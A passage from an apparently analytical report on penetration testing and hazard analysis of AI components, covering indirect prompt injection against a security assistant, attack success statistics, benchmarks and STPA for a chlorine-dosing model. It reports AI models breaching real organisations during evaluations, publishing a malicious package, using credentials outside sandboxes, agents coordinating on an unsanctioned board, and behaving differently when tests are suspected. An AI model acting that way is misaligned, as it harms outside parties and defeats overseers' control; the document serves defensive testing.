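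| Influence surface | Web pages that the assistant looks up during an investigation |
| Scenario | A page connected with the intrusion contains text intended to make the alert look harmless |
| Induced behaviour | The assistant recommended a lower severity in 15 of 50 runs, compared with 1 of 50 without the text |
| Objective violation | Analysts confirmed 9 downgrades without sufficient evidence |
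| Reproducibility | Number of runs, model and prompt versions, settings, retrieved pages, tool permissions |
| Operational impact | Late response to an active intrusion |
| Repairs | Show analysts the original alert, mark outside text as untrusted, require evidence for every downgrade |

The centre needs the reproducibility entry after it has made repairs. Without the model version and the retrieved pages, nobody can tell whether a later test passed because of the repair or because something else changed.

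The procedure has five possible outcomes. The constructed test would count as a confirmed penetration. If the attack worked only when the assistant had permission to close tickets unaided, it would be a conditional penetration, and removing that permission might be enough to prevent it. If the assistant repeated the page's claims but still escalated the incident, the testers would record a behavioural susceptibility, which deserves monitoring. If the assistant misrated the alert just as often without the page, the centre would have a quality problem. If no attack worked, the testers could say only that these scenarios failed under these conditions.

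To repair the weakness, the centre can protect the underlying computers and accounts, limit what untrusted text reaches the assistant, restrict what the assistant may do, or add checks on the outcome, such as independent review of every downgrade. Blocking the exact wording of the planted page would be a poor repair, because the next attacker can use different words.

### OWASP's guidance and model red teaming

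OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* gives testers a ready-made list of 32 tests: 14 for the application, 7 for the model, 6 for the infrastructure and 5 for the data. Indirect prompt injection, poisoned training sets and supply-chain tampering each have their own test. OWASP released version 1.0 in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, and classes the guide as an incubator project.

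The list extends beyond security in the usual sense to include tests for biased content, invented facts, toxic output and users' over-reliance on AI, problems that can occur without an attacker. Under Allahbakhsh and colleagues' definition, an invented fact is a penetration only if an attacker induced it and it defeated an objective.

Tests from a fixed catalogue are easier to repeat and to compare across systems, and they can include attacks the testers might not have considered. But a general test for prompt injection will not show whether the centre still escalates serious incidents. A tester can use the catalogue to find weaknesses, then use the objectives to decide which of them matter to the service.

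OWASP also publishes the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a set of requirements that testers and auditors can check one by one. It has three levels. Most production systems should meet at least the second, and the third is for critical infrastructure and other high-value targets.

Red teaming of models usually starts from harmful output, such as dangerous instructions that a model should refuse to give. OWASP's Gen AI Red Teaming Guide is broader, covering both weaknesses in the model and problems in how developers connect it to other systems (OWASP, 2025). Allahbakhsh and colleagues want red teaming and penetration testing to converge. Under their proposal, a red team's result would become a penetration finding once the team had shown a feasible influence path and a violated objective.

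OWASP AI Exchange describes penetration tests for agents that cover four layers: the model's reasoning, the tools, the infrastructure, and the messages that agents send one another. Testers should try long conversations as well as single requests, because a model that refuses at first may comply by the tenth exchange. They should also report which layers they left untested, so that a client who reads "no critical findings" knows whether they tested the tools, for example.

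Few testers have all the necessary skills. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would use a team that includes people who know cloud security, machine learning, human behaviour and the client's line of work. That mix is expensive, so a smaller firm may have to combine an ordinary testing company with its own staff, who at least know what the service must never do.

### Whether any bad output becomes a finding

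Language models often make mistakes, so defining a vulnerability by behaviour might seem to let testers report every odd answer as one. The client would then pay for a long list of errors and overlook the dangerous ones.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues anticipate this objection. They do not count a misrated alert as a penetration if nobody induced it, or an invented detail in a summary if the incident still reaches an analyst. They also reject findings such as "the model was fooled", which specify neither an attacker nor a consequence. Running the alert without the planted text is important for answering the objection. In the constructed test, the assistant recommended a lower severity in 2 per cent of runs without the text and 30 per cent with it, so ordinary error cannot explain most of the failures.

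The objection is stronger against how people might use the definition. A tester can produce almost any number of findings if the objectives are loose enough. If the centre's objective were "summaries must be accurate", planted text that changed one date would count as a penetration. Allahbakhsh and colleagues accept that objectives depend on context and involve value judgements. The person responsible for the service should therefore approve the objectives before the test, and testers should list problems outside those objectives separately.

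It is also unclear what counts as a violation. Allahbakhsh and colleagues include behaviour that "materially contributes" to a failure, and their criteria for the security assistant count a recommendation to close a real incident, whether or not an analyst accepts it. The constructed attack succeeded in 15 runs (30 per cent) by that standard, but in only 9 (18 per cent) if the downgrade must be completed. Two honest testers could therefore report different rates for the same system, so the report should give the number of successes at every stage.

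OWASP AI Exchange instead counts a prompt injection test as failed if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. An organisation may accept a successful attack if it triggers an alert and staff can respond in time. This approach is better for deciding what to repair first, but it relies on an estimate of likelihood. OWASP AI Exchange advises assuming that attackers know the published attacks, and advises against dismissing a severe outcome because it was rare in testing.

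Testers can sensibly use objectives to decide what counts as a finding, and harm and likelihood to decide how urgent it is. Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that such findings have no agreed severity score. A useful score would have to account for how much authority the AI component has and whether anyone can undo its actions.

### What commercial tests have found

The largest set of figures from real engagements comes from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. Its customers are not a random sample of organisations, and it benefits if readers conclude that they need more testing.

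SecurityBrief UK reports that Cobalt's 2026 study drew on tests at more than 2,700 organisations and a survey of 450 security professionals. Many of those organisations presumably had only conventional software tested, so the AI figures are based on fewer than 2,700. According to Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, testers rated 32 per cent of findings in AI and language-model applications as high risk, compared with 12 per cent across all findings. Customers had fixed 38 per cent of the high-risk findings in language-model applications, the lowest rate for any type of application. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* puts the ratio between the two high-risk rates at 2.7 and reports that it has held for two years.

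The ratio compares the share of findings that are high-risk, not the number of flaws per system. Suppose testers find 4 high-risk and 8 lesser flaws in an AI application, and 4 high-risk and 29 lesser flaws in an ordinary application. The high-risk share is 33 per cent in the first and 12 per cent in the second, although both have the same number of high-risk flaws. A difference of this kind is plausible because developers have spent decades improving how scanners detect minor flaws in ordinary software. The figures show that a finding in an AI application is more likely to be serious, but not that AI applications have a greater number of serious flaws.

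SecurityBrief Asia reports that the typical organisation in Cobalt's data fixes 86 per cent of its high-risk findings. This figure may not be comparable with the 38 per cent, because a typical organisation's repair rate can differ greatly from the share of all findings that get fixed. If nine organisations each fix 9 of 10 findings and a tenth fixes 10 of 100, the typical organisation fixes 90 per cent, but only 48 per cent of all findings get fixed. AI flaws may still be much harder to repair, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

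Cobalt's figures for the previous year also show low repair rates for AI. *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (April 2025) reports that firms had fixed 21 per cent of flaws in generative AI applications, compared with 69 per cent of serious findings overall.

Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* reports that the median time to repair high-risk AI flaws rose from 19 days in 2025 to 36 in 2026. Cobalt attributes this to customers fixing the easy flaws first and then moving on to those that require a new design, a supplier's help or retraining. That would be consistent with the low repair rates, since there is no simple patch for a model that follows planted instructions. But the figures would look the same if customers were working more slowly. The median also probably covers only the flaws that customers fixed, which would exclude the 62 per cent of high-risk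 flaws still open.

In the survey, one in five organisations reported a security incident involving a language model in the past year, 18 per cent were unsure and 19 per cent preferred not to answer. The true share among the respondents could therefore be anywhere from about 20 to 57 per cent.

None of these figures can be used to test the definition that Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose. That would require testing companies to record which objective each finding violated and how often the attack worked.

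### Rules of engagement for behavioural tests

Penetration testers use real attacks, which can damage a system even when the testers are skilled. The client and the testers therefore agree on rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may attack, how, and when they must stop. Scarfone and colleagues advise using a copy of the system if a test might interrupt the service or expose personal data, but warn that copies usually differ from the live system, so testers may miss flaws. For an AI component, the copy needs the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system.

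Allahbakhsh and colleagues would extend the rules of a penetration test to cover the system's behaviour. The client has to state whether testers may plant documents, create false tickets, alter sensor readings or trigger tool calls. At the security operations centre, text planted in the live system could cause analysts to miss a real intrusion. Testers should therefore work on a copy that receives recorded alerts, with its tool for isolating laptops connected to a dummy that only logs the request.

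If testers publish planted content on the open internet, another company's assistant might also read it. They should put it where only the target can retrieve it, and remove it afterwards. OWASP AI Exchange recommends checking that a deleted document is also gone from the search index and that no temporary copies remain, since the assistant may otherwise keep finding it.

Ordinary penetration tests can also reach systems the client doesn't own. Scarfone and colleagues therefore tell testers to verify that every public address on the target list belongs to the client before they start, and to avoid accidentally probing a neighbour's wireless devices. A human tester can notice an unfamiliar company name and stop.

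### Evaluations that reached real organisations

AI developers also test how well their models can hack, which makes the model the attacker. These tests need technical barriers as well as rules, because an instruction to stay within scope is only text for the model to interpret. In 2026, evaluations at two leading developers reached organisations that had not agreed to take part.

Anthropic disclosed the first group of cases on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. A malicious package that Mythos 5 put on PyPI ran on 15 systems.

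The cause was the test configuration, which did not stop models from reaching real targets when they were supposed to attack practice ones. The package shows why a list of forbidden companies would be an inadequate safeguard, since anyone can install software from a public index, including people who are not on any list.

OpenAI's case involved many agents at once. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, suffered an attack from 11 to 13 July and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI, which was running the evaluation, did not conclude until 20 July, four days later, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026).

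METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

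At least three parts of the set-up had failed. The agents could communicate with one another, they could reach an outside company, and nobody stopped them in time. If METR is right about the motive, the scoring also gave them a reason to look beyond the test, whereas a human tester unsure how the report would be graded could ask the client.

Preventing a repeat depends mostly on ordinary engineering. The test network should block every outside connection by default, and practice targets should run inside it. The agents should hold no credentials that work elsewhere. Before the evaluation, someone should try to connect from the test network to the outside and confirm that the attempt fails. During the evaluation, a person with authority to stop it should watch a log that the agents cannot alter. The organisers also need a contact plan so that they can warn an affected company within hours.

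Responsibility is harder to assign when developers bring in specialists such as Irregular, a security company that runs hacking evaluations with AI laboratories. The contract should name who builds the barrier, who checks it and who can stop the test, because otherwise each side may assume that the other has taken care of these tasks. Anthropic reported in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations.

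These cases also show a gap in the definition of penetration by behaviour. OpenAI's agents penetrated Hugging Face in the ordinary sense. But no outsider is known to have induced the agents' behaviour, so under this definition OpenAI's own system would not count as penetrated, even though it had violated an obvious objective. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would class such a failure as non-security and might pass it to the quality team. That is too low a priority for an agent that can act on real systems, so the assessor has to analyse harmful actions whether or not there is an attacker.

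## What repeated tests can and cannot prove

Penetration tests of AI components produce success rates for attacks, and a client needs to know how much those rates can prove. In the constructed test of the security assistant, a planted page got a serious alert downgraded in 9 of 50 runs. After the centre changed the analysts' screen, the same attack would have worked in 2 per cent of runs. An intruder who fails can try again, so a low rate per run does not by itself show that the system is safe.

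An attack that fails once may work later even if the attacker changes nothing, because the model's outputs vary between runs, and so may the pages it retrieves and the attention of the analyst on duty. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

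1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

At 2 per cent, the intruder has a better than even chance after 35 attempts.

These figures apply when nobody stops the attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting staff, who then shut the attacker out for good, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is p ÷ (p + d − pd). For an attack that works 1 per cent of the time, this chance is 17 per cent if staff notice one failure in twenty, and 5 per cent if they notice one in five. A centre that cannot make its model more resistant can still protect itself by noticing failed attacks and shutting the attacker out.

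### What a test without failures proves

Testers often report that no attack worked. The same arithmetic shows how much that is worth. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n runs without a success is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the rate at which such a clean result would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

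| Runs without a success | Upper bound on the success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The confidence level describes the test method. If attacks worked 1 per cent of the time or more, at most one 300-run test in twenty would record no successful attacks. The true rate may be far below 1 per cent, but the test cannot show that.

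A clean test gives little assurance about later runs. Someone who starts with no view of the success rate, treating every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, should conclude after 300 clean runs that the chance of another 300 clean runs is about 50 per cent.

One success among the 30,000 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. The testers also have to recognise every success. If an automatic grader misses a fifth of them, 300 apparently clean runs support an upper bound of 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

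Large tests take a lot of human time when each run needs a person to take part. The attack on the security assistant succeeds only if an analyst confirms the downgrade. If each run takes an analyst ten minutes, 30,000 runs take 5,000 hours.

### How the assumptions break

The bound holds only if the runs are independent, the test inputs are representative of those the system will receive, and the system does not change.

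Running one planted page 300 times measures how often that page works. The result is little evidence about a page with different wording, because all 300 runs share the first page's weaknesses. The runs provide less information than 300 independent observations would, just as Kohli's nine judges gave about as much information as two independent votes.

Repeated attacks can also succeed less often than the formula predicts. Suppose an attack works 5 per cent of the time on average across ten equally common kinds of alert. If all ten are equally vulnerable, at least one of 100 attempts on an alert will almost certainly succeed. If the attack works half the time on one kind and never on the other nine, the chance of a success in 100 attempts on a randomly chosen alert is only about 10 per cent. Real results fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections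 better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. The formula predicts 38 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with a hundred.

This offers a defender little reassurance, because an attacker who finds out which kind of alert is vulnerable will use only that kind, and the first attempt will succeed half the time.

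A representative set of test inputs is hard to define when an attacker will choose the real ones. A tester can estimate how often the assistant makes ordinary mistakes by drawing alerts at random from last month's records. Testers have no comparable set of attacks to draw from, and an intruder will look for the inputs that the testers left out.

The model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the outputs of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 mentioned a possible test more often than those of earlier Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. Running more tests of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval without correcting any resulting error.

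If a system changes during a long test, the earlier runs tested a different system. Suppose testers make 1,000 runs a day and the provider replaces the model after 20 days. By day 30 they have 30,000 runs without a failure, but only 10,000 of those were on the current model. They can therefore put its failure rate below 3 in 10,000, rather than below the 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 runs on the same model would support.

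Successive versions of a model can differ greatly. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Each update did better, but a customer could not have known that from tests of the previous version.

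### Why testing cannot prove very high reliability

Engineers of life-critical software met these limits long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in about 10 billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

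Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, also examined a possible short cut, in which programmers fix each bug as they find it and a statistical model extrapolates from the falling failure rate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. On that trend, the programmers would have had to fix 23 bugs to meet the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years.

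Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. An AI component that makes one important decision a day meets the first condition, but a language model usually needs longer than a tenth of a second, and someone still has to judge its answer. Butler and Finelli add that a failure rate that changes over time requires even more testing, because testers have to estimate it separately for each period.

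In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also published in 1993, Littlewood and Strigini asked whether other evidence could fill the gap, including failure-free testing, models of a system's structure and records of good engineering practice. They concluded that combining such evidence supports stronger claims than any one source, but still not claims of ultra-high reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the later safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level, but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

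Most AI-dependent services need much less. A contact centre might accept one seriously wrong refund in a thousand, and 3,000 clean runs on representative queries could support that claim. But if a model controls a chemical plant's valves, the operator should not base the safety claim on tests of the model. The plant needs a limit outside the model, such as a mechanical stop that prevents a valve from opening too far whatever command the model sends. Even the million-year figure covers only accidental failures and does not account for someone searching for an input that makes the system fail.

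### Fixed benchmarks and attackers who adapt

A fixed benchmark tests every model against the same attacks, so its scores are easy to compare. But developers can improve a model against those attacks without making it much safer against others, and the attacks do not change after they fail.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of an AI programming agent in which no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. It also describes a later targeted attack by one researcher that worked roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time on a small sample. If the 720 runs in the commissioned test were independent, they would put the success rate below 0.4 per cent. If repeating a scenario adds little information, the upper bound is about 4 per cent. Neither figure applies to attacks unlike those tested.

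OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too high for the tests to measure further progress. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the automated attacker it built in response, which was trained through self-play, where models improve by competing with one another. Such an attacker can make far more attempts than a human team and change its approach as it learns, but it may miss attacks that people outside the company would think of.

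The largest public record of human attackers adapting to AI agents comes from a competition in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their operators' rules. The agents used 22 models in 44 realistic scenarios with simulated tools. Participants saw the results immediately and competed for $171,800 in prizes. AI systems judged the attempts, and human experts were available for appeals.

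More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Depending on what one counts, that can sound reassuring or alarming.

| What one counts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Attempts | About 3.4% |
| User sessions, average | 12.7% |
| Target behaviours that participants induced at least once in every model | 100% |

Participants succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions when they used indirect prompt injection, compared with 5.7 per cent when they addressed the agent directly. This matters for the security assistant because its attackers mostly have to use indirect injection.

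Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per behaviour, they induced violations for 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100 per cent for most models. These rates apply to an attacker who starts with a collection of proven attacks, so a beginner would do worse. But attackers share successful attacks, and those that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. The researchers planned to publish test cases but keep the leaderboard private, so that developers could not score well by tuning their models to known attacks.

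The competition's results probably overstate the danger from an outsider who cannot see how the target responds. An intruder who plants a page for the security assistant may never learn whether the assistant read it. The models are also old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

### Attack rates in the 2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model before release. Some now report how often attacks succeed within different numbers of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from the July card for Claude Opus 5. The figures come from an indirect prompt injection benchmark made by the security company Gray Swan.

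| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Single attempts succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. A buyer who saw only those figures might think both models were practically immune. If attempts were independent, the rates after 15 would be about 3.0 and 7.2 per cent. The card reports somewhat lower rates, so some scenarios are again probably easier to attack than others.

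In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on the external benchmark. Newer independent figures come from a tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the success rate within 15 attacks was 2.3 per cent against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* specifies that these were 15 different attacks. Fifteen repeats of one attack would be an easier test to pass, so a report should state which it used.

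The success rate of attacks also depends on what the model is doing. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time at one attempt and 78.6 per cent within 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 per cent. A firm that uses the model to operate desktop software can therefore learn almost nothing about its own risk from the coding result.

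The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser-agent scenarios. If these were a random sample of the scenarios the agent will meet, we could be 95 per cent confident that it is vulnerable in fewer than 2.3 per cent of them. That is a good result, but it cannot show that the problem is solved.

Some developers publish too little for a comparison. In June 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave rates for up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI gave one score for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. A developer that reports results for 200 attempts can therefore look worse than a rival that publishes less or nothing at all.

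### How to state a rate

Allahbakhsh and colleagues ask for an evidence record that includes success rates and the conditions under which they were measured. A usable statement for the security assistant before its repair would contain the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trials and result | 50 runs, 9 completed downgrades (18%) |
| Interval | 10 to 31%, at 95% confidence |
| System | Exact model release, prompt version, settings, documents and tool permissions |
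| Attacker effort | One outsider, one page, two days of preparation, no view of the assistant's responses |
| Conditions under which the result lapses | A change to the model, prompt, tools, data sources or analysts' screen; a new published attack on similar systems; six months |

After the centre's repair, the attack succeeded in one of 50 runs, a rate of 2 per cent with an interval from about 0.4 to 10.5 per cent. The repair probably helped, but because the interval extends above 5 per cent, the centre still cannot claim that fewer than one attack in twenty will work.

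A test report should state how many hours, how much money and how many different attacks the attacker used, as well as the number of attempts. A specialist who spends a month studying the assistant may need only one attempt, while a script may make 10,000 poor ones. If the attacker can try repeatedly, the report should give success rates measured at several numbers of attempts instead of extrapolating from a single one.

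The lapse conditions should be events that somebody can notice. If the provider does not announce model changes, the centre needs an early expiry date and regular checks with known cases. When a condition occurs, the old rate is only a historical record, and the centre has to decide how much to retest.

The report should also include every series of tests, not just the last. If attacks succeed 1 per cent of the time, a series of 300 attempts has about a 5 per cent chance of containing no successful attacks. A team that runs ten such series without repairing anything has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one with no successful attacks, which it could then show the client.

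## Wrong, missing and unstoppable actions

An AI component can cause harm even when nobody attacks it, and attack success rates do not measure that risk. Control failures occur when a component with authority to act gives a wrong command, gives none when one is needed, or acts at the wrong moment, or when people cannot correct it in time. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had no known attacker behind them, and a dirty sensor can lead even a well-tested model to do harm.

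### The control loop at a water plant

In a constructed example, a water company uses a learned model to dose drinking water with chlorine, which kills microbes. The goal is to keep the water leaving the plant between 0.5 and 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre. Every few minutes the model reads the water's flow, its cloudiness and the chlorine left after treatment, and sends a command to the dosing pump. The pump changes the treatment process, sensors downstream measure the result, and their readings return to the model as feedback. A human supervisor sees the same readings and can change the goal, overrule a command or switch to manual dosing.

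Engineers call this a control loop. The controller, here the model, chooses commands using its picture of the process. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) notes that accidents often occur when that picture is wrong. If slime on the chlorine sensor makes it read low, the model treats safe water as underdosed and adds more chlorine. In ordinary software, an engineer can often find this picture in the program's variables. A learned model has no such variables, so the assessor has to infer it from what the model does.

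The supervisor has authority over the model, but Leveson and Thomas (2018) warn in the *STPA Handbook* that authority does not guarantee that commands are followed. For example, a pump may keep running after an operator presses "stop". When a diagram shows an arrow from the operator to the model, the assessor therefore still has to test whether the model follows the operator's commands.

### Four kinds of unsafe command

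System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a systematic way to search the control loop for dangerous commands. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. At the plant, the loss is illness among customers, and the hazards are too little or too much chlorine in the water. The analyst then draws the control loop, identifies when each command would be unsafe, and works out how those circumstances could arise.

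Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Each gives the plant a constraint that it can test.

| Kind | Unsafe command | Constraint | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed but missing | A storm muddies the river and the mud uses up chlorine, but the model does not raise the dose | If the reading stays below 0.5 mg per litre for five minutes, a simple backup controller takes over and doses at 3 mg | Freeze the model's output on a test rig, feed in low readings and time the takeover |
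| Harmful when given | The model keeps raising the dose because a dirty sensor reads low | The pump never adds more than 4 mg per litre, whatever the command | Command the maximum dose at several flows and measure what the pump delivers |
| Mistimed or misordered | The model starts the dosing pump before the water is flowing, so chlorine collects in the pipe | The dosing pump cannot start until water has flowed for 30 seconds | Send the commands in the wrong order and check that the pump stays off |
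| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The model ends a raised dose during a brief clear spell in the storm | A raised dose continues until the water has been clear for an hour | Replay a recorded storm with a clear spell in it and check the dose |

An analyst describes each unsafe command in five parts: the controller, the kind of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because raising the dose is right in a storm but dangerous when the sensor is dirty.

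The tests do not require knowing how the model works, since the constraints apply to the pump and the equipment around it. But the constraints can conflict. If the river is so muddy that it uses up 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre, the cap on the dose leaves none to kill microbes, so the plant also needs a rule for shutting off the supply. A raised dose may also last too long if the model loses its connection and the pump keeps its last setting. The backup controller should therefore take over after ten minutes without a new command, because simply returning to the normal dose during a storm would leave the water underdosed. A chlorine sensor that sticks at a normal value would give both the model and the backup a false reading, so the backup needs its own sensor.

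STPA can take a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 5 components and 20 commands can have 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios that could lead to losses. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA took much less time and money than older methods in the comparisons they know of, but they are the method's main proponents. A plant with little time should begin with the commands that could do the most irreversible harm.

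### Failure mode analysis and fault trees

The older methods mostly start from component failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the parts of a system, the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure. For example, the dosing pump can stop, leak or stick open, and engineers have decades of records on how often pumps fail in these ways. FMEA remains a good way to examine the plant's pumps, valves and sensors.

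FMEA works poorly for the model because nobody can list all the ways learned behaviour can go wrong, and an entry such as "gives wrong output" is too broad to help anyone choose a safeguard. FMEA can also miss accidents in which no part fails. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. The sensors on the legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew that such sensors did this, but the software's requirements did not mention it, so the software treated the signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

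A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards through combinations of events. At the plant, too much chlorine reaches customers if the model orders an excessive dose and the cap on the pump fails. Suppose the first happens on one day in 100 and the second on one day in 1,000. If they are independent, both happen on one day in 100,000.

The model and the cap may not fail independently. Both rely on the flow meter, because the cap limits chlorine per litre. Suppose the meter reads double the true flow on one day in 5,000. On those days the model orders twice the chlorine the water needs, and the cap lets it through. Overdoses then occur on about one day in 4,800, 21 times as often as first calculated. A fault tree can include this branch, but only if the analyst thinks of it. Tracing the feedback in the control loop makes the shared meter easier to spot.

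The figure of one day in 100 is also doubtful. Leveson and Thomas argue that such calculations are valid only for events that follow a stable statistical pattern, and that the behaviour of software and people does not. Their claim is slightly too strong for AI components, since testers can measure how often a model errs on a given set of inputs. But that rate may change in a wet spring or with a new version of the model. It is safer to use a wide range for the model's error rate and check whether the plant would still be safe at the highest rate in that range.

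STPA has the opposite weakness. It is a worst-case method, as *RL-STPA* (2026) points out, and does not estimate how often anything will happen. An assessor can use STPA to find dangerous commands, repeated tests to measure how often the model gives them, and a fault tree to combine the results with equipment failures.

### Hazard analysis for language-model agents

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to systems built on learned models. *RL-STPA* adapts it to controllers that learn by trial and error, because the original steps assume components that engineers designed piece by piece. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) covers a system in which language models call other software. It expands STPA's four kinds of error into a checklist of six: a command may be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. The researchers found language models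 useful for working through the checklist, with people reviewing the results.

Using a language model to carry out hazard analysis creates a new component to analyse. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that works this way. The hazards it found include a call to the model that the tool never logs and a report that the tool emails while validation errors are still unresolved. Both come from the software around the model, so a better model would not remove them.

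*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives constraints for the most advanced AI systems by turning each hazard into a state that the system must not enter. One constraint requires safeguards to match the model's actual capabilities at all times, which is hard to test until someone decides how to measure capability. A more practical constraint requires the system to detect when a model has outgrown its safeguards, then either strengthen them or restrict the model. An assessor can test this by installing a more capable model on a copy of the system and checking whether the change triggers a review.

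The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), joint guidance on agents, has examples that fit the same scheme. For example, an agent whose goal is to maximise a server's uptime might switch off security updates because they require restarts. The command to install an update is then missing, although the agent is meeting its goal. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, the agencies recommend using system-theoretic methods, which include STPA, to analyse agents and choose safeguards.

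### Human override as a time budget

Organisations often name a human supervisor as the safeguard against wrong commands. To find out whether this works, the assessor can treat the override as a time budget:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

Suppose overdosed water takes 40 minutes to reach the first customers. The company times each step in a drill, once on a quiet night and once after a run of false alarms.

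| Step | Quiet night | After false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Notice: the water reaches the sensor, the alarm sounds and the operator looks | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Understand: the operator tests a sample by hand | 12 | 12 |
| Decide: the operator phones the shift manager | 5 | 5 |
| Act: the operator closes the outlet valve | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 36 | 46 |

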